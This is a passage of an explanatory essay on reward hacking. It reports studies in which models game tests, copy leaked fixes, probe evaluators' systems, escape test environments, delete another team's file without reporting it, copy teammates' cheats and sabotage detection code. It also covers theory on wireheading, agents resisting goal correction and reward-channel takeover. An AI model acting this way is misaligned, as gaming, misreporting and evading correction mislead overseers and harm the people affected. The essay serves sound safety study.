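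METR's cases included models that found leaked solutions or copied the grader's answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models still look for answers to unfamiliar problems when none are available. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects and included fixing a memory leak in the Linux kernel. Gui chose tasks that models only sometimes solve, blocked internet access, and removed all later versions of the code. Nine models tried each task three times with the same tools and instructions.

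Nearly every model searched for the finished fix. Typically, a model first attempted the task legitimately, got stuck, and then searched the project's history for later changes. Some went on to search the history's raw storage and then the rest of the disk. Models rarely searched for the fix on the easier tasks, and never did on two of them.

Both models from the Chinese company MiniMax went looking on nine of the ten tasks from two of the projects, FFmpeg and LLVM. Kimi K2.7, from another Chinese company, did so on none of the ten, apart from one query about installed packages, which Gui considers normal for that task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made the same query, and that was its only such search in all 20 tasks.

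Some of this may not have been cheating. A programmer who learns that somebody has already fixed a bug would usually be glad to use the fix. Gui counts remembering a fix from training as honest but trying to download it as cheating, and GLM 5.3 Flash did both in one run. It recalled the published code, tried to fetch it, failed, and then worked out its own solution. The evidence of cheating is stronger for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which in one run reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the answer might still be in the benchmark's copy of the project.

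Cheating is easier to label when rules define what is allowed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers cybersecurity tests in which models search a simulated system for a hidden string of text. The rules limit where a model may look and what it may attack, and an automated monitor flags actions that break them. Every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates, over 475 runs per model, of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

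These are probably underestimates, since the monitor can miss attempts. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI accidentally made one task impossible, and a model working on it tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent left its test environment, and in August OpenAI disclosed two more escapes, as Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*.

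Another way to get reliable labels is to plant loopholes in the tasks. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and language-model judges can both misjudge whether an agent has cheated. The benchmark therefore adds known loopholes to ordinary terminal tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Because the loopholes are planted, an agent's cheating rate on the benchmark is weak evidence of its rate on tasks without loopholes.

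### Rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

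| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found a similar pattern among somewhat older models in eight settings, some of them unrelated to programming. All the models gamed their instructions to some extent, Grok 4 the most and Claude models the least.

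The measured rates depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6% in the British tests, which involved breaking into computers, and GPT-6.2 Sol's was 1.1% in Gray Swan's, which involved everyday tasks, so the difference doesn't show how much OpenAI reduced cheating. Gray Swan's definition is also broad enough to include deleting another team's file to free up space, which could as easily be carelessness as an attempt to fool a scoring system.

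Comparisons within one test are safer, and a few disputed labels can't explain a range from under 1% to over 60%. All these systems are large language models, and none is known to contain explicit code for maximising the score. If this general design determined how often an agent games its proxy, the rates should be much closer together.

Capability does not explain the range well either. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, have a substantial effect. Gui reached a similar conclusion from the differences between models that used identical tools, and thinks the models learned to look for answers by training in environments that leaked them.

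Commercial models differ in size, data and architecture as well as in training methods, and companies keep many of the details secret. To separate the effects of training from those of architecture, researchers have to train the same network in different ways.

### One network, several kinds of training

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader gave full marks if a test function written by the model ran without an error, so a function that tested nothing earned the same marks as a correct solution. The researchers then measured how often the model gave a wrong answer along with a test function that always passed.

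| Training | Cheating under the training prompt | Cheating when the prompt forbids it | Correct answers under the training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| With the usual penalty for drift | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| With a prompt that encourages cheating | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| With a penalty for drift under the default prompt | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

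The researchers devised the last method themselves. They trained the model under a prompt that gave it the role of a programmer, and penalised it for answering differently from the original model when that prompt was absent. They reasoned that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. If training doesn't change that character, the model can get better at programming without becoming more willing to cheat. The usual penalty also stopped the cheating, but the model learned less.

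Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so the new method's lead over the usual penalty is uncertain. Cheating clearly fell, from 42–55% under four different prompts to 0.2% or less, in a network with the same layout and starting weights. But the experiment covers only one small model and one loophole, and the researchers knew what the loophole was when they measured the results.

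The gridworld experiments also suggest this. Qwen3-235B's Instruct and Thinking versions are the same size and differ mainly in training, but only one completed laps in Boat Race.

A model's architecture and early training may influence which loophole it uses. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues first trained four open models on documents about how programming tests work, then trained them for 500 steps against tests that the models could bypass. All four learned to cheat. Two tended to end the test early with a signal that meant success, while another tended to alter how the tests reported failures. The fourth started cheating later and did it less.

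Hu and colleagues adapted their method from a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In that study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real products. These environments were more realistic than the artificial ones in Anthropic's earlier *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, although the researchers chose ones they knew to be vulnerable.

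The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. If the training prompt had said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the sabotage largely disappeared.

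Training can therefore move one architecture from almost no gaming to a great deal and back. Design may still matter in the broader sense of the four questions about agents, but nearly all the language models in these studies are roughly alike on those questions. They have no written goal, past reward has shaped their policies, and they can compare options while they work. Comparing them with one another therefore cannot show how often a very different kind of agent would game its proxy. Training may also change how a model chooses its actions, for instance by teaching it to reason at length first, so explanations based on training and design overlap.

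### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also learn to cheat while it works, with no further training. Hu and colleagues showed coding agents several solutions that a cheating teammate had written for other tasks, then counted how often the agents cheated on a new task. A solution counted as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the faulty tests and failed a stricter set, which is a more demanding standard than a judge's opinion.

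When shown ten examples of the more readily copied trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. GPT-5.5 cheated in only 0.4%, but when its first attempt failed and it could try again after seeing the error messages, it cheated in up to 29.5% of those cases, depending on whose solutions it had seen. Many of the smaller open models hardly ever cheated, but this may be because they could not use the trick rather than because they resisted it.

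Opus 4.7 had the lowest of the four cheating rates quoted from the British tests. Its result suggests that a model that seldom cheats by itself may still readily copy another agent's cheating.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a cheat will spread along a chain of agents, each of which sees k passing solutions from the one before. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats if exactly one of those k solutions is a cheat, and let u be the chance that it solves the task when none of them is. While cheats are still rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing solutions by about

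R = kθ / u.

If k is 5 and θ is 0.1, R is 1.25 when agents solve 40% of tasks honestly, so the cheat spreads. When they solve 80% honestly, R falls to about 0.63 and honest solutions displace the cheat. This is one reason cheating lasted longer on hard tasks. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common at each step, and the code comments justifying it became more persuasive.

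Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in total. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a later problem with no examples to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen no earlier work.

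Agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had rejected them, and 34% of the agents who saw a rejected cheat went on to cheat. Hu and colleagues had more success with reviewers that blocked bad solutions before delivery, although these reviewers also rejected some honest work. The two results are compatible, since a reviewer can keep a cheat out of the final product but leave it where other agents can read it. Removing rejected solutions from the shared record would be a sensible precaution.

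An agent can copy a teammate's trick without searching for a loophole or caring about reward. It may treat the accepted solution as an example of what people want. The amount of gaming in a team therefore depends partly on what the agents can see of each other's work, which is not part of any single agent's design.

### No pattern copied on a vast scale

None of these systems has come close to filling the world with copies of one easily made pattern. The nearest equivalents are the CoastRunners boat and the gridworld agents in Boat Race, which repeated a small rewarding movement for as long as the game lasted. Cheats also spread through Vaid's networks of 256 agents, but they spread by agents imitating their neighbours rather than by one maximiser producing many copies.

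Reports from ordinary use also describe mostly small harms. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking. The model rated about 79% of all the incidents as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they exclude any cheating that users didn't notice.

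This is weak evidence against the argument for mass copying, because most of the tests could not have produced mass copying. A coding task usually awards one point for passing, so a second copy of the same cheat earns nothing. The argument's first premise, that the score adds up over instances, therefore fails in such tasks. The agents also had few resources. Gui's agents could read files but not change them, and the gridworld agents had 50 moves. CoastRunners rewarded repetition without limit, but the boat could hit targets only as fast as the game replaced them.

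## Agents that maximise a signal and agents that maximise a fact about the world

Those experiments on language models cover only one broad kind of agent. Theorists have compared several idealised kinds, and much of their work concerns what an agent's score depends on. The smile-counting robot maximises a signal if it scores plans by the number its detector will output, and a fact about the world if it scores them by how many people will be smiling.

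### AIXI, an ideal maximiser of signals

The usual starting point is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. It starts knowing nothing about the environment and treats every computer program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis.

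In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, wrote the decision rule for agents of this type in three lines. Slightly simplified, they are:

next action = the a with the highest V(ha)

V(ha) = Σ P(o given ha) × V(hao)

V(h) = w × u(h) + the highest V(ha)

h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and V(ha) is the value of taking action a after that history. The second line is an expected value over every observation o that might follow. The third line adds the utility of the latest step, u(h), to the value of the best action available next. For AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward. The weight w is 1 for every step up to a fixed horizon and 0 after that. The agent therefore considers every action, every possible result, every action it could take after that, and so on up to the horizon.

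AIXI gets its probabilities by weighting programs. It discards any program that contradicts its history and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so simpler explanations count for more. Suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the other, or 80% of the total. If it predicts a reward of 1 for telling a joke and the 12-bit program predicts 0, the joke's expected reward is 0.8.

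Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in a precise sense, but no computer could run it exactly. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that AIXI definitely maximises reward, though whether trained networks resemble AIXI is a separate question. AIXI's utility u(h) is a number it reads from its latest observation, so its decision rule has no term for happy families or anything else the designers care about.

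### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagined giving such an agent a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. With each ordinary action, the agent also sends the box a program, which the box uses to rewrite the next observation before the agent receives it. The box represents any way the agent could alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards. According to the wiki page *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

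Ring and Orseau considered four types of agent, which differ only in their utility and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (includes AIXI) | The latest reward | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
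| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to show itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides what it wants to learn about |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not know at first that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward per step it could earn without it. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least p per step, and not trying it has at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is 67% when r is 0.5 and 91% when r is 0.9. Raising r may delay the agent's use of the box but will not prevent it, since exploration can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

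The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, it will use the box by the time p exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%.

The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward and can still see everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves. Ring and Orseau then supposed that the environment could rewrite the agent's code. They argued that, in a simple case where the only alternative is a useless program, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to preserve its code, because losing its code is the only remaining risk once the box guarantees its reward.

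Muehlhauser and Helm thought that a reward maximiser might never become superintelligent because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. On Ring and Orseau's account, a reward maximiser that did model itself would put protecting its hardware first.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this type, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest number feasible in the programming language, about 10¹⁶. This is more than the agent could earn through any amount of ordinary success on the grid.

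### Scoring the predicted world

Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that agents could calculate utility instead of receiving it as a reward. An *observation-utility* agent applies a fixed function to its history of actions and observations. For example, the function could give the robot no credit for smiles that appear after it picks up a poster. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of behaving reliably does a task, then some function of the history rewards doing the task but not faking it. The function can do this by giving utility only while the agent behaves in that way. But a designer who could write that function could usually program the behaviour directly. A function of observations alone does not prevent faking, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent shows.

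*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history and then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs rather than about seeing them, so he would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were.

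The two versions of the smile-counting robot would evaluate their plans like this:

| Plan | Smiles the detector is expected to report | People expected to be smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a joke at dinner | 2 | 2 |
| Hold a poster up to the camera | 24 | 0 |
| Edit the counter | The largest number it can hold | 0 |

A robot that maximises the middle column edits the counter, while one that maximises the right-hand column tells the joke. The second robot knows that the poster would fool its detector, but it gains nothing from this because it scores outcomes by whether the people in its model are smiling. Nor would it gain by altering its camera so that it later believed the family was smiling. It chooses using its present model, which predicts that the family would still be glum and the robot's later belief would be false.

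Faking the camera feed would also make the robot worse at its job, because it needs to see which jokes fail. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent observes a variable that is randomly set to true or false every four steps and stays the same in between. The agent scores 1 each time it predicts the value correctly. If it watches the variable, it is always right on three of every four steps and right half the time on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it feeds itself false observations, its average falls to 0.5.

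This second reason disappears in a completely predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Such an agent would gain nothing by deceiving itself, but it might lose nothing either. Hibbard also relies on examples and does not prove that every agent of this kind would avoid the delusion box.

Writing the utility function is harder, because the designers must specify the goal before they know what the agent's learned model will contain. Hibbard suggests descriptions such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which the agent would try to match to something in its model. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps looking. The agent's model may also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

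### Planning with the current reward function

An agent that can't gain by fooling its camera might still gain by changing the rule that turns observations into a score. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they need different solutions. Editing the smile-counting program tampers with the reward function, while holding up the poster tampers with its input.

Their solution for the reward function is *current-reward-function planning*, which they trace to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts what the future will be like and scores it with the reward function it has now. A standard agent maximises

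Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a future time t and Θₜ is the reward function's setting at that time. An agent that plans at time k with its current function maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

On the grid with rocks and diamonds, a standard agent gains by stepping on the tile that makes rocks valuable. An agent that plans with its current function still values the future rock at −1, so it gains nothing by stepping on the tile. Its best plan is to deliver only the diamond, for 1 point.

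An agent can also preserve a mistake in its reward function. Suppose the function wrongly favours rocks at first, and the user will correct it if the agent walks past. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. Hibbard similarly proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent will not choose to change its own utility function.

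Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores this effect and plans on the false assumption that its current goal will govern everything it does later. Under that assumption it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

A third approach is to build an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. The agent would go to the user as soon as possible to find out what that is, and it might also interrogate the user by force to get the information.

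Everitt and colleagues list conditions for these results that designers could easily overlook. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines can read the reward function, the agent might change its own goals to persuade them that it will cooperate.

An agent that plans with its current reward function can still tamper with that function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Its reward function counts the diamonds in view, so it gives a high score to a future with pictures on the lens. If the agent also uses that camera to find its way around, it has a reason to avoid the pictures, because they obstruct its view. It loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

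To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea and have the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera feed. The function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. A robot that is 90% confident that the family is happy might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), but as (0.1, 0.9) after retraining. An unchanged reward function would then reward the robot for making the family miserable. More generally, if the reward function wrongly scores some beliefs as success, the agent can game it by getting into situations that produce those beliefs.

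### The box that displays a number

All of this assumes that designers can express a goal in terms of the world. "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" (Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) is about agents that have to work out their goal from the rewards they receive. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a short version of the argument.

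Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, and a program reads the number in the image and passes it to the agent as its reward.

The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. Cohen calls the theory that reward depends on the box the *distal* model, and the theory that it depends on the camera the *proximal* model. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will reject the distal model and start maximising the number the camera sees.

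In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen explains the argument's six assumptions, roughly as follows:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out finding the distal model vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
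4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. If the agent has a wide enough range of actions, some plan would probably let it take control of its reward for good, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find that plan.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win.

This example uses invented numbers to show how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 per step honestly and gives the proximal model a 1% chance of being right. Running the test means giving up one step's reward, or 0.7. If the proximal model is right, the agent can earn 1 per step from then on, a gain of 0.3 per step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain from the test is 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3, so the agent runs it. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.015, so the agent doesn't run it. If the agent gives the proximal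 model a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected gain is too small to justify the test even with 1,000 steps left.

Assumptions 5 and 6 make the result dangerous. Once the camera registers a 1, the agent can still increase its expected reward by making interference less likely. It would gain from raising the chance of permanent success from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, and more energy could always raise that chance further. The agent would therefore have an incentive to use all the energy on Earth to defend its camera against asteroids and human interference, which would leave none for growing food.

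An interviewer suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that if the designers signal this with a button, the proximal model only has to become "reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button". He thinks enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and he would like other researchers to investigate this.

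### Which assumptions critics deny

Cohen describes agents for which some of the assumptions fail. Assumption 3 fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler theory than one that includes a planet and a computer on which somebody could interfere with the score. Assumption 4 fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test would take too much of the time it cares about.

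Assumption 2 fails for the agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). This agent considers a range of plausible models and judges each action by the model that gives it the lowest value. If reward measures the operators' satisfaction in one of those models, seizing the camera gets a low value, so the agent never tries it and never learns that it would have worked. The argument also doesn't cover systems that only imitate people. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that such systems threaten humanity with extinction.

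The interviewers had doubts about assumptions 5 and 6 because large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and because several equally capable agents might hold one another back. Cohen thinks such agents would be more likely to cooperate to secure all their rewards, since a defence against comets would protect them all. That is a reasonable answer about rival agents, but the example of the box and the camera provides no evidence that taking over the world is possible. Somebody could accept the argument as far as the piece of paper and still expect the engineers to switch the agent off.

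Other critics deny that a capable agent must care about reward. Turner's objection concerns what training produces. A commenter on Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* argues that an agent could deliberately pursue high scores in video games because it likes games or is competitive, without valuing reward for its own sake.

Cohen answers that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and that the agent can interfere with that observation. But an agent can use a score as evidence without making the score its goal. A driver who wants to stay under the speed limit relies on the speedometer and has no reason to tamper with it.

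Cohen would probably say that this driver is sure of the distal model. In his terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" and one that believes its reward comes from winning are the same agent, and both need an enormous initial bias towards that goal. Much of the disagreement is therefore about assumption 3, and about whether designers or training can supply such a bias for real-world tasks as easily as for chess.

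### Cheap smiles in the real world

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that ordinary reward hacking calls for rewards that capture the task better, whereas wireheading calls for architectures in which agents cannot control their reward signals. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would work indefinitely against increasingly capable agents, so they prefer designs that give the agent no reason to tamper with it. One such design is a robot that scores the people in its model of the world. This robot gains nothing by changing the number on its smile counter, even if it can reach the counter.

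The robot still needs a recogniser to decide which things in its model count as smiling people. If the recogniser accepts dolls, a warehouse full of dolls gets a high score. This is specification gaming without wireheading, because the dolls are real, the camera shows them accurately, and the robot's model describes them correctly. A more accurate model would not help, because differences between dolls and people do not affect the score if the recogniser ignores them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

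Scoring the world can even make mass copying more likely. A robot that maximises its smile counter gains nothing from more posters once the counter reaches its maximum, although it may use a great deal of energy to guard the counter. With the prices and scores used earlier, a robot that scores the world gains from each of the twenty million printed smiles it can afford, including those that no camera will see. Yudkowsky's galaxy of molecular smiley faces therefore requires the kind of design that Hibbard proposed as a cure for self-delusion.

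## The objection that only a rigid, logic-based design would behave this way

Hibbard did not accept that his machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Many people react the same way to the jars and the dopamine drip, feeling that a machine clever enough to carry out such a plan would know better.

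Whether a machine would act on its knowledge may depend on how it represents its goal. As the machine learns, an explicit goal could stay fixed, but one spread through a network might change.

### Hibbard and the ghost in the machine

Hibbard expected that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also make it better than any human at recognising faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied, in an email Hibbard posted on his website, that an AI does not review its code and hand it back if something is wrong. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote. He later called the imaginary reader of the code a ghost in the machine. If the code counts molecular smiley faces as smiles, the machine pursues them, which seems stupid only by comparison with what the programmers wanted. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same tank photographs, could still have learned to recognise the weather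 instead of tanks.

Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, and had not demonstrated a general problem.

Hibbard and his critic were partly talking about different recognisers. A machine can distinguish people from pictures and still pursue pictures if the recogniser in its goal accepts them, like the robot that makes dolls. Hibbard's original proposal kept that recogniser fixed, so it would not have changed as the machine learned more. In his 2006 reply, he promises a better recogniser for the goal, which would probably reject crude smiley faces. But a recogniser can be very accurate on ordinary faces and still accept patterns designed to fool it, like the images Nguyen and colleagues produced.

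### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore turned Hibbard's complaint into an argument about design:

1. The frightening stories assume a particular type of machine, which he calls a *Canonical Logical AI*.
2. They also assume that this machine will act on its conclusions whatever the evidence against them. He calls this the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*.
3. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong.
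4. It would therefore know that it was fallible while acting as if it were infallible, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction.
5. Another type of machine avoids the contradiction, and a logical machine would redesign itself to become one.

A Canonical Logical AI stores its knowledge as symbols, each with a clear meaning. Logical rules combine the symbols into statements about the world, give each statement a degree of truth, and derive new statements from old ones. The symbols have no inner workings that could make their combinations unpredictable. The AI may use a neural network for a task such as vision, but not at its core. A goal-management system holds the goals as statements, breaks them into subgoals, and looks for the plan with the highest expected utility.

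The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility still allows the machine to be uncertain. It might conclude that a dopamine drip will make people happy and put the probability at 97%, but it cannot consider that the reasoning behind both the conclusion and the 97% might be wrong. Loosemore thinks it would have plenty of reason to suspect this. Abstract terms have unclear boundaries, probability estimates contain errors, and limited computing power forces the machine to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where a search happened to stop.

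Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the Maverick Nanny that its plan to put people on dopamine drips comes from a design error. The story works only if the Nanny replies that it doesn't care. In a longer online version of the paper, he adds that a machine that ignored such glaring evidence would probably have ignored similar evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

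His alternative is a *Swarm Relaxation Intelligence*:

| | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Symbols with clear meanings | Units that may mean nothing individually |
| How it reaches a conclusion | It applies logical rules to statements | Many units adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints |
| Where its goals are | In explicit statements | Spread through the system, like its knowledge |
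| General-purpose examples in 2014, by Loosemore's count | None | About seven billion human beings |

A *weak constraint* is a consideration that counts for or against something without settling the matter. Suppose a drip gets 5 points because people would report more happiness, but loses 4 because they protest, 3 because it involves force and 2 because it resembles things that people call harm, for a total of −4. A picnic gets 2 points for happiness and loses none, so it wins. A logical machine whose only goal is reported happiness would compare only the 5 and the 2, and choose the drip.

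Loosemore predicts that a logical machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to take in as much context as possible. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become a Maverick Nanny.

### Checking with the programmers

Loosemore also complains that the stories neglect an obvious safeguard, *checking code* that compares the machine's plans with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would do this without first asking their permission.

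The answer depends on what the checking code does. If approval adds to the score, the machine gains by getting approval in the easiest way, which may be rewiring. If the machine may not act until it has approval, it needs approval for the rewiring too. Loosemore means the second design, which Yudkowsky's example does not refute.

A commenter on the online version found a different gap in the checking code. The machine could ask permission to build tiny robots that will increase human happiness, which sounds harmless, and then use them to take control of the programmers while fully obeying the code. So the code also has to make the machine disclose whatever the programmers would want to know, and something has to recognise what that information is.

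Loosemore suggested that the machine could check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them, and consult a sample of people if it uses force. Another commenter doubted that designers could find the right concept of force among the machine's own concepts. A concept that matched ours in every test might still leave out verbal manipulation. Loosemore replied that a swarm system would automatically class manipulation as force, because it would connect both with deception and harm. Such a system may understand manipulation this way, but his critics were mainly worried about its goals.

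### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued that the machine, which he likened to a genie, would know what its makers meant but not care. Barnett (2023) explains in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Bensinger meant the machine would pursue the goal in its code too exactly, rather than disobey it, and would be indifferent to what the programmers had hoped the goal would achieve.

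A system *understands* a goal if it can tell which outcomes would satisfy it, and *has* the goal if those judgements guide what it does. In a human example from a MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes, people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. They keep their desires even though they understand the process that produced them.

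Several commenters on Loosemore's essay used this distinction against his second step. They agreed that a machine certain of all its conclusions would be absurd, but denied that the stories require such a machine. The Nanny can revise its beliefs as readily as anyone. When it calculates expected utility, its beliefs determine the probabilities and its goal determines the utilities. When the programmers protest, the Nanny becomes almost certain that they regard its goal as a mistake. If its goal counts only dopamine, this belief does not lower the utility it assigns to the drip. The belief might still affect its behaviour, for instance by leading it to expect that somebody may try to switch it off. One commenter suggested calling the assumption "goal infallibility" instead.

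Loosemore thought the critics had missed his point. He described a gardening robot whose goal is to pick strawberries. Its planning system concludes that it must use a flamethrower, although all its information about strawberries indicates that this will produce smears of charcoal. He said the doctrine meant only that designers had hardwired the robot to go ahead anyway. He also reported that Steve Omohundro, who had written about the drives of AI systems, readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the machines under discussion.

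The flamethrower is a poor analogy for the dopamine drip. Burning the strawberries fails to achieve the robot's own goal, so a competent planner would reject the plan. The drip achieves the goal in the Nanny's code and fails only by the programmers' standards. Loosemore's argument that such a machine would never have become superintelligent has the same weakness. A planner that often burned strawberries would learn very little, but one that pursued dopamine competently could learn as well as any other.

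One reader noticed that Loosemore had also changed the doctrine. In the paper, the machine cannot consider that its reasoning has gone wrong, but in his replies it realises that the plan is stupid and has to carry it out anyway. The machine in the replies has an unfortunate goal, but its beliefs are consistent, so it has no contradiction to remove by redesigning itself. Like the paperclip maximiser, it would also resist a change of goal, because a version that listened to the programmers would install fewer drips.

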